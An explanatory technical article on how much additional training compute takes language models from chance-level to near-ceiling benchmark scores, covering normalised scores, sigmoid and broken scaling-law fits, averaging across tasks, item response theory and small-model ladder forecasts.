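# How much more training compute takes a language model from a low score to a near-perfect score on a benchmark

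## The question and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on very large amounts of writing. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model with little training does about as well as guessing, but with enough training a model of the same kind gets nearly every question right. How much more computation this improvement takes depends on the benchmark, and on whether the score is for a single narrow task or an average over many.

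Developers care about the answer because they have to judge whether a ten times larger training run is worthwhile for a task that current models fail. Some forecasters of AI automation also use the compute gap between easy and hard benchmarks as a hint of the gap between the easy and hard parts of human work.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. Hardly anyone counts them directly. The usual estimate needs two numbers, the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text:

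training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of 6. Running the model over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

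The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra computation for long passages of text. More importantly, it covers only the final training run. A small model that learns from the outputs of a large one (distillation) benefits from the compute used on the large model, which the formula doesn't count. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, excluded distilled models when relating capability to compute.

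Training runs differ so much in size that their compute is easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, 3 OOMs are a factor of a thousand, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. Charts of benchmark scores usually show compute in OOMs on the horizontal axis, which makes it easy to miss that each OOM adds ten times as much compute as the one before. If a rise in score spans 3 OOMs, a model two thirds of the way across that span has used only a tenth of the compute of the model at the end.

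### Chance, ceiling and the normalised score

The chance level of a benchmark is the accuracy expected from guessing. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a widely used benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its chance level is 25%, so a raw accuracy of 25% shows no knowledge. On a benchmark with open answers, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, the chance level is close to zero.

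The ceiling is the highest attainable score. It would be 100% if every answer key were right, but Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. Some keys mark a wrong option as correct, some questions have two right answers or none, and some are too unclear to answer. If a perfect model lost the marks for all of these questions, the ceiling would be about 93.5%. It is probably a little higher, because a good model will sometimes match a faulty key.

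The normalised score puts chance at 0 and the ceiling at 1:

normalised score = (raw accuracy − chance) ÷ (ceiling − chance)

Applied to the accuracies that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for people and for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the formula gives the following.

| Who answered MMLU | Raw accuracy | Normalised, ceiling 100% | Normalised, ceiling 93.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 0 | 0 |
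| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 26.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Non-specialists recruited online | 34.5% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 43.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The ceiling matters mainly near the top of the scale. A normalised score of 90% corresponds to a raw accuracy of 92.5% if the ceiling is 100%, but 86.7% if the ceiling is 93.5%. An analyst who overlooks the faulty answer keys will conclude that the final gains take a great deal of compute, when no questions remain that the models can get right.

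The effect can be much larger in a single subject. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on those without errors. On a chart of raw accuracy, the model would appear to be about halfway up the curve when it was already near the top.

Saturation is a related term that describes a benchmark at a given date rather than one model's score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, count a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level observed. If the best models score about the same but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

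By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined were saturated. That share depends on how they calculated statistical noise. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they computed the noise as though each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. On a test of 14,000 questions with a top score of 90%, another model therefore has to trail by about 9 percentage points before the difference counts, compared with less than one point under the ordinary calculation. When they used the actual number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category of saturation.

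### Why the curve is S-shaped

Language models are trained to lower their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token of a text, and not directly to raise benchmark accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, which means that each tenfold increase in compute (one order of magnitude, or OOM) lowers it by the same percentage whatever the starting point. In their fit, that percentage is about 11%, and the relation held over eight OOMs. They noted that the curve has to flatten before it reaches zero, because human writing is not fully predictable and some loss would remain however large the model. The part of the loss that more compute can remove is called the reducible loss.

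Accuracy has to behave differently from loss because it is bounded at both ends. When a model is much too weak for a benchmark, its loss can fall over several OOMs of compute while its score stays at chance. The score then climbs until it reaches the ceiling, where it stays even if the loss keeps falling. The GPT-3 models show the first part of this pattern on MMLU, where those with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored within about one point of 25% and only the 175-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that on an easier test of common sense, the smaller models were already well above chance and improved more steadily with size. These models were further along the curve for that test than for MMLU.

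The usual formula for such a curve is a sigmoid, a smooth S. Ho and colleagues chose it as the simplest way to describe a score that rises roughly in a straight line over the range where a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is the S-shaped function, which runs from 0 to 1, and C is the model's capability, a number fitted to all its scores together. D is the benchmark's difficulty, which sets where on the capability scale the climb happens, and α is its slope, which sets how steep the climb is. Capability is distinct from compute, but in their data it grew roughly in a straight line with OOMs of compute, so the same S appears when compute is on the axis. The bounds on accuracy guarantee that the curve is flat at both ends, but not that the climb between them is smooth or symmetrical, which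 has to be checked for each benchmark.

### Effective compute

Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a better model than it did a few years earlier. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If the methods of 2025 need a tenth of the FLOP that the methods of 2020 needed for the same result, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 is 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. The distance in OOMs between two amounts of effective compute does not depend on the base year, because changing the base year multiplies both amounts by the same factor.

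How fast efficiency improves is much less certain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 (0.8 OOMs) each year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The range is so wide because they first had to work out how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They had enough data for only three model families (sets of models of different sizes trained with one recipe), all generations of Meta's LLaMA, and these gave central estimates of factors of 4, 5 and 20 a year.

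This affects any comparison between models of different ages. Two models with equal training compute, released two years apart, differ by about 1.6 OOMs of effective compute on the central estimate, but the range is zero to 3.4.

A single multiplier makes sense only if better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned that the savings may be larger for large training runs than for small ones, but they did not have the data to test this. The savings might also differ between tasks. If a new method helped a lot with mathematics and very little with recall of facts, no single multiplier would describe its effect.

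### Width and spread

The width of a benchmark's rise is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute between a normalised score of 10% and one of 90%. The spread between benchmarks is the number of OOMs between their midpoints, where the normalised score reaches 50%, or between the points where models first reach some other stated score.

The width of the rises and the spread between their midpoints can vary independently. Suppose that models score 10% on benchmark A at 10²² FLOP and 90% at 10²⁴, and that they reach the same scores on benchmark B at 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. Both rises are 2 OOMs wide. If the curves are symmetrical, the midpoints are at 10²³ and 10²⁶, a spread of 3 OOMs. If benchmark B were another 3 OOMs harder, the spread would be 6 OOMs, but both rises would still be 2 OOMs wide. Both rises could also be 6 OOMs wide and centred on the same point, in which case the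 spread would be zero.

In practice the two get mixed up, partly because many benchmarks average over tasks of different difficulty. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU overall, but 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. The overall score climbs as models rise above chance on one subject after another, so some of the width of the MMLU curve comes from the spread between subjects.

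### The effective FLOP gap

Tom Davidson uses both quantities in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He forecasts how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. To do this, he estimates the gap in effective compute between the two and divides it by the rate at which the largest training runs grow.

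He named the distance the effective FLOP gap. It is the number of OOMs of effective compute between training AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and training AI that can readily perform all of them. Several words in this definition carry a precise meaning:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts and the turning of the wrench does not.
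- Each task has a weight equal to its economic value in 2020, which Davidson measured by what people earned while doing it.
- AI can "readily" perform a task if it would be profitable for organisations to adapt their work to it, and if they could do so within a year by making it a priority.
- The starting point of 20% is, as Davidson admitted, fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could be enough for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

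The gap therefore runs from the threshold at which AI can do the first fifth of the work, by value, to the threshold for the last task. In the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks are a landscape and AI capability is a rising tide. The area of each piece of land represents a task's economic value, and the gap is how far the water has to rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it. In this picture, width would be how far the water rises between first reaching one field and covering it completely.

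Davidson's best guess for the gap is about 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he found anything from about 1 OOM (10 times) to about 8 OOMs (100 million times) plausible. He drew on evidence from biology and from machine learning, including benchmark curves, but thought it could inform the guess only weakly. If effective compute in the largest training run grew by half an OOM a year, 4 OOMs would take about eight years, not counting any help from AI in its own development. He rated the gap as a very important and very uncertain input to the forecast, second on both counts only to the total compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task.

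## What a sigmoid implies about width

Once a benchmark's curve has a formula, its width follows by algebra. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (x − m)))

Here s is the normalised score and x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so a step of 1 in x is one OOM. The midpoint m sets where the score rises, and the steepness k sets how fast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the same relation for the error instead of the score, with separate constants for each model family and each benchmark. A value of k therefore describes a benchmark together with a training recipe, and the rise on the same benchmark may be wider for another family. If a study fits the curve to the natural logarithm of compute, k is 2.3 times the fitted coefficient.

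### From steepness to width

Solving the formula for compute gives x = m + logit(s) ÷ k, where logit(s) is the natural logarithm of s ÷ (1 − s). The midpoint drops out when one value of x is subtracted from another, which leaves the width between any two scores p and q:

width = (logit(q) − logit(p)) ÷ k

The logit of 0.9 is 2.20 and the logit of 0.1 is −2.20, so the width from 10% to 90% is 4.39 ÷ k.

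| Scores | Width in OOMs | k = 1 | k = 1.6 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 2.77 ÷ k | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% to 90% | 4.39 ÷ k | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 5% to 95% | 5.89 ÷ k | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1% to 99% | 9.19 ÷ k | 9.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

Reading a slope off a chart is often easier than fitting k. The slope of the logistic curve is k × s × (1 − s), which is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals k ÷ 4. A benchmark that gains 25 points per OOM at its midpoint has k = 1 and a width of 4.4 OOMs, and one that gains 40 points per OOM there has k = 1.6 and a width of 2.7 OOMs.

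Extending the midpoint slope as a straight line underestimates the compute needed. At 25 points per OOM, a straight line gets from 50% to 90% in 1.6 OOMs, but the logistic curve takes 2.2 because its slope falls to about a third of its peak by 90%. Near the top, each tenfold cut in the remaining errors takes about 2.3 ÷ k OOMs. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes slightly more OOMs than going from 50% to 90%.

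### Endpoints, chance and ceiling

As the table shows, the width of a curve measured from 5% to 95% is more than twice its width from 20% to 80%, so two studies can report very different widths for the same curve. If the curve is logistic, dividing each width by the constant for its endpoints makes the widths comparable.

Errors in the chance level or the ceiling are harder to spot, because they change k itself. Suppose two models from the same family score 40% and 70% on a four-option benchmark, and the second had ten times the compute. The width these scores imply depends on how the analyst normalises them.

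| Assumed chance | Assumed ceiling | Normalised scores | k | Width, 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.40 and 0.70 | 1.25 | 3.5 OOMs |
| 25% | 100% | 0.20 and 0.60 | 1.79 | 2.5 OOMs |
| 25% | 93.5% | 0.22 and 0.66 | 1.92 | 2.3 OOMs |

Ignoring chance adds an order of magnitude here. The ceiling makes little difference because neither model is near the top, but it can matter a lot to an analyst who waits for models to reach the 90% mark. If the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100% and the true ceiling is 93.5%, the mark (92.5% raw accuracy) is actually a normalised score of 98.5%, and the measured width grows by 44%, from 4.39 ÷ k to 6.31 ÷ k. If the true ceiling is 92%, models can't reach the mark with any amount of compute, because it is above the ceiling.

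### When compute acts through loss

The logistic curve is symmetrical on a log scale of compute, so going from 10% to 50% takes as many orders of magnitude as going from 50% to 90%. Real curves may be lopsided because compute improves accuracy by lowering the loss. Researchers therefore often use one formula to predict loss from compute and another to predict accuracy from loss.

For the first step, many researchers use a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which is known as the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they trained:

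L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that compute cannot remove. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, with exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a fixed budget must be divided between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). At the best division, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens, so α × A ÷ N^α equals β × B ÷ D^β. The two loss terms, A ÷ N^α and B ÷ D^β, therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β). This power is −0.154 with the published exponents, so ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.154, or about 70%, of the reducible loss.

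That figure is fairly robust. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula with its published constants fitted them badly. The constants had been rounded too coarsely, and the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, imply that each OOM removes 34%. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted a single exponent of 0.353 for both terms, which gives 33%. Kaplan and colleagues' figure of 11% per OOM is lower because it is a share of the whole loss, including E.

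Each OOM of compute removes a fixed share of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute reductions get smaller. Starting from a reducible loss of 1, successive OOMs remove 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10.

In the second step, accuracy is usually a sigmoid function of loss. Suppose a benchmark's normalised score is 10% at a reducible loss of 0.6, 50% at 0.4 and 90% at 0.2. Each 40-point gain needs the same reduction in loss, but the first takes 1.1 OOMs of compute and the second takes 2.0. Someone who measured the first gain and assumed the second would take as much compute would predict a width of 2.3 OOMs, when the true width is 3.1.

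The stretch can be much larger. If the score were 50% at a reducible loss of 0.3 instead of 0.4, it would approach 90% only as the reducible loss approached zero, so no finite amount of compute would be enough to reach 90%.

The stretched upper half depends on the sigmoid being symmetrical in the loss itself. If it is instead symmetrical in the logarithm of the reducible loss, each OOM of compute is an equal step along the curve, which is then an ordinary logistic. The theory doesn't settle which is right, so this result is a reason to check for asymmetry rather than assume it.

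The loss in the formula above is also an average over general text, and the loss on a particular benchmark may fall at a different rate. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicts the loss on the task itself from parameters and tokens, then converts it to accuracy with a sigmoid. The formula for the first step fitted the small models well, with average errors of 0.2% to 1.2%. The fit got worse on every task when compute alone replaced parameters and tokens. Any curve plotted against compute alone has this weakness, because it leaves out how well the compute was divided between model size and training text.

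A small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. In the example above, the total loss at the midpoint would be about 2.1 (with E at 1.69), and a 1% error in it would move the predicted score by almost 6 points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the sigmoid from loss to accuracy fitted well, but errors in the predicted loss were enough to spoil the forecasts. Loss predictions also get less reliable as they extrapolate to more compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula's predictions worsened as the compute gap to the larger models grew.

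*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted both types of formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested them on larger ones. Formulas that predict accuracy directly from compute consistently did better. In one case the two-step formula fitted the smaller models more closely but still mispredicted the larger ones. The two-step form is probably more useful for understanding why a curve might be lopsided than for predicting how wide it will be.

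### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible formula. It joins several power laws, each of which would be a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, by smooth bends that they call breaks:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x ÷ dᵢ)^(1 ÷ fᵢ))^(−cᵢ × fᵢ)

In this formula, x is the raw quantity of compute (or of data or parameters) and y is a measure of performance such as the error rate. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the overall scale, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. The symbol ∏ means that the expression after it appears as a factor once for each break. Break i happens at dᵢ and changes the slope by cᵢ, and a smaller fᵢ makes the break sharper.

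For a benchmark that starts flat at chance and has one break, this simplifies to a formula for the normalised score:

1 − s = (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1 ÷ f))^(−c × f)

If c × f = 1, this is exactly the logistic curve, with k = 2.3 ÷ f. f controls how fast the score first climbs away from chance, and c controls how fast the last errors disappear. Because the logistic curve requires c = 1 ÷ f, fitting it to low scores also determines how fast it predicts the last errors will disappear.

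Suppose two benchmarks both have f = 1, but the first has c = 1 (a logistic curve) and the second has c = 0.25. If the curves are aligned so that their first gains coincide, reaching a score of 10% on the second takes only 18% more compute than on the first, but reaching 90% takes nearly 280 times as much. This is because the rise from 10% to 90% spans 1.9 OOMs of compute on the first and 4.3 on the second. With the usual noise in benchmark scores, nobody could tell the curves apart from their first ten percentage points.

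Caballero and colleagues tested their formula against four others on results that they had withheld from the fit. Their formula made the best prediction in 75% of the language cases, and no rival did so in more than 10%. One rival, which includes the logistic curve as a special case, was never the best. But there were only 20 language cases, and half of them concerned loss on text or translation instead of benchmark tasks. The ten benchmark cases all used models with 262 million parameters, and the formula made the best prediction in seven of them. The horizontal axis also showed training data instead of compute.

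In their experiment on four-digit addition, they trained small models on between 144 and 1,008 examples, and the error rate began to fall much faster at around 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples, well past the break. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points from 415 upwards. They concluded that if a sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest model tested, there is currently no way to predict what follows it.

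The extra flexibility makes the formula harder to fit. With one break and a flat start, it has five constants to estimate, and a model family often has only a handful of sizes. Caballero and colleagues found that seven of the GPT-3 models were enough to predict the performance of the eighth on some tasks, but that many other tasks would need considerably more models.

### Why an average is wider than its parts

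We can calculate how much averaging several curves, such as those for MMLU's subjects, widens the resulting curve. The slope of a normalised curve shows how much of the score is gained at each level of compute. These gains add up to 1, so we can treat the slope as a probability distribution. For a logistic curve, this distribution has its mean at the midpoint and a variance of π² ÷ (3k²).

Averaging the curves of many tasks mixes their distributions. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance of their means. If all the tasks have the same steepness, this gives:

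variance of the average curve = π² ÷ (3k²) + variance of the midpoints

The width from 10% to 90% is 2.42 standard deviations for a logistic curve and 2.56 for a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so a variance converts easily into an approximate width. If each task has k = 3, which makes it about 1.5 OOMs wide, and the midpoints are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 OOMs, then the task curves contribute a variance of 0.37 and the midpoints contribute 1.44. The total variance is 1.81, so the standard deviation is 1.34 OOMs and the average curve is about 3.4 OOMs wide. An analyst who took this to be the width of a single task would overestimate it by a factor of more than two.

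The calculation cannot be run backwards. All of the following sets of tasks produce an average curve of the same width.

| Steepness of each task | Width of each task | Standard deviation of midpoints | Width of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.28 | 3.4 OOMs | 0 | 3.4 OOMs |
| k = 2 | 2.2 OOMs | 1.0 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |
| k = 3 | 1.5 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |
| Instant jump | 0 | 1.34 OOMs | 3.4 OOMs |

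The four average curves also have almost the same shape. When their midpoints are aligned, they differ by at most about one percentage point, which is less than the noise in most benchmark results. A smooth average could therefore come from tasks that all improve slowly together or from tasks that jump from failure to success one after another, and distinguishing them requires separate scores for each task. An average curve 3.4 OOMs wide does limit the spread of the tasks' midpoints, to a standard deviation of at most about 1.4 OOMs.

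When the tasks' midpoints fall into separate groups, the average score no longer follows a sigmoid. If two tasks are each 2 OOMs wide, with midpoints at 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, their average rises only from 46% to 54% between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Over that range, models score near the top on the first task and near the bottom on the second, so a chart of the average would make progress look stalled halfway.

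### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams taken by people, models each question on a test separately. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly is σ(d × (θ − z)), where σ is the logistic function, θ is the test taker's ability, z is the question's difficulty and d is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test takers. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form, with a whole benchmark in place of each question.

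*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,612 saved versions of language models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters and found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, x. Each question has its own logistic curve, with steepness d and midpoint z when plotted against ability. If ability is a × x + b, the same curve plotted against x has steepness a × d and midpoint (z − b) ÷ a. The benchmark score is the average of these curves, so the averaging formula applies to the questions within a benchmark as well as to separate tasks.

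By their estimates, the standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. How much this spread widens the benchmark's curve depends on the questions' discrimination. If every ARC Challenge question had a discrimination of 1, the spread would make the average curve only about 4% wider than the curve for a single question. If the discrimination were 4, the average curve would be 57% wider.

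Truong and colleagues also split each benchmark into an easy part and a hard part, estimated each model's ability from the easy part alone, and used those estimates to predict the curve for the hard part. The predictions were generally close, and abilities estimated on an easier set of science questions also predicted the curve on ARC Challenge. This seems more hopeful than the addition experiment, but the method requires the difficulty of the hard questions, which comes from the results of models that have already attempted them, so it can't give the width of a benchmark on which every model so far scores at chance.

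### The quantization model

In item response theory, even a single question has a gradual curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a language model learns knowledge and skills in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not. Some pieces help with prediction more often than others, and the model learns the most frequently useful ones first.

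They also assume that the frequencies follow a power law, with the piece in position i on the list needed with a frequency proportional to i^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n pieces still makes errors wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of the later pieces gives a reducible loss proportional to n^−α. If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss falls as a smooth power law even though the model learns each piece all at once.

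The quantization model also gives a rough estimate of the spread between skills. Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill has to appear a certain number of times in the training data before a model learns it, so a skill that appears a tenth as often needs ten times as much data. It is also about 8.4 times further down the list and needs 8.4 times as many parameters, using the α of 0.083 that they measured on the Pythia family of language models. Together, these increases require about 84 times the compute, or 1.9 OOMs. On these assumptions, a benchmark whose skills differ a hundredfold in frequency would have thresholds spread over almost 4 OOMs. The data estimate is less reliable than the parameter estimate because, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more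 training steps.

The model works well on an artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues built to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, at different points for different puzzles, and the average loss fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in real language. The Pythia models' loss dropped at one model size on some words, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most words draws on many pieces. By the same reasoning, a benchmark improves gradually if the skills it needs are far apart on the list, and abruptly if it needs only one skill or several that are close together.

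They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accept that it may be simpler to treat all learning as gradual. Even the sudden drops they found might be noise, because they trained each model size only once. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show whether a skill appears in a jump or whether its average over many runs rises smoothly.

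## Experiments that train one model family at several sizes

Before paying for a large training run, a developer can train smaller models with the same architecture, data and settings, and extrapolate the trend in their scores. Only the amount of compute changes, so better algorithms can't explain any of the improvement. The resulting curves isolate the effect of compute better than any others available, but the experiments below fitted only roughly 3 to 5 OOMs of compute, and on most benchmarks the largest models still scored well below the ceiling.

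None of these studies published a width. The widths given here are arithmetic on the constants of their fits.

### Forecasts from early 2024

*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) studies over-trained models, which are trained on many more tokens than the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for their size. Over-training wastes some training compute but produces a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Gadre and colleagues predicted loss on general web text from the size of the training run, then predicted the benchmark error rate from that loss. The small models used to make these predictions took about a twentieth of the training compute of the larger models being predicted.

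Their forecast was for the average error over 17 benchmarks, which cancels much of the noise but gives no width for any single benchmark.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) forecast its largest model's accuracy on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. The researchers used training runs of up to 10²² FLOP to predict the probability that the model would assign to the right answer, then converted this probability into accuracy with a sigmoid. The largest model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 3.6 OOMs more than the largest of those runs, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

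They fitted the sigmoid partly to older Llama models, which were trained with more compute than the new small ones, so the upper part of the curve was not purely extrapolated. They published no constants for the fit, so it can't be used to calculate how much more compute a model needs to go from a low score to a near-perfect one.

The method soon became common. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses it with a separate sigmoid for each benchmark and refits the curves to resampled data to estimate how uncertain the forecasts are.

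### Model ladders

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* extended the two-step method to eight benchmarks and to over-trained models, using much less compute. Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Each run took between 4 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as the two models whose scores it was meant to predict, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger of these took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.3 OOMs more than the largest ladder run.

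| Benchmark | Predicted accuracy, 13 billion parameters | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The least accurate prediction was for ARC-Challenge, which Meta had forecast well. The ladder overestimated the loss on the benchmark's answers by 9%, and the sigmoid then underestimated the accuracy at a given loss. When Bhagia and colleagues instead used loss on general web text as the intermediate step, the relative error on ARC-Challenge fell from about 17% to between 1% and 4%, but the error on MMLU rose from about 1% to between 2% and 5%.

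Large errors in predicting accuracy from loss can be partly anticipated, because they tended to occur on benchmarks whose loss varied more between neighbouring saved versions of the largest ladder model (a correlation of 0.82 over ten benchmarks).

The fits are little help in estimating width. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply a width of about 6 OOMs for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. For six of the other seven benchmarks, the fitted curve never reaches a normalised score of 90%, even with unlimited compute. On ARC-Easy it levels off at a raw accuracy of about 79%, yet the two large models scored 85% and 87%. The curve for CommonsenseQA reaches 90%, but only after about 19 OOMs, at around 10³⁷ FLOP. These results come from fitting seven or more constants to small models whose scores covered only the lower part of the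 curve.

All these scores also depend on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues used ranked classification. They measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option, without listing the options together in the prompt, and counted the most probable option as its answer. In the more familiar format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. Every model on the ladder scored at chance in that format.

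The two larger models also started at chance when they had to pick a letter. The smaller of the two then improved rapidly at around 70,000 training steps, and the larger at around 20,000. Each model improved at about the same step on every benchmark. Given the batch sizes, both rises came at 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The models probably learned how to answer by letter at that point, since they are unlikely to have learned science, law and common sense all at once. Scores on the same questions can therefore rise gradually in one format and abruptly in the other.

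### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

By late 2025, the two-step method had a simpler rival. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped loss altogether and fitted the normalised score s directly to training compute C:

s = exp(−A ÷ C^α)

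A and α are constants for each benchmark, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at 20. The curve is S-shaped but not symmetrical. Its width from 10% to 90% is 1.34 ÷ α, and about 61% of that width lies above the midpoint. Fitting a symmetrical curve to the lower half would therefore underestimate the width by about 22%.

Krajewski and colleagues chose this formula because it fit the data, and they offer no theory for it. In Gadre and colleagues' approach, accuracy above chance grows exponentially as loss falls, and loss falls toward a floor as a power law in compute. Substituting the second relation into the first gives Krajewski and colleagues' formula, apart from the ceiling.

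OpenAI had already used a direct fit in 2023, according to Krajewski and colleagues, to forecast GPT-4's success rate on programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute. The average success rate rose smoothly with compute, although larger models did worse than smaller ones on some individual problems.

Krajewski and colleagues tested their formula on larger models that they had left out of the fit and that took up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken neural scaling law. Its largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When they compared this direct formula with the two-step method, the average error was 1.5 points for the formula and 4.4 and 4.7 points for the two-step versions.

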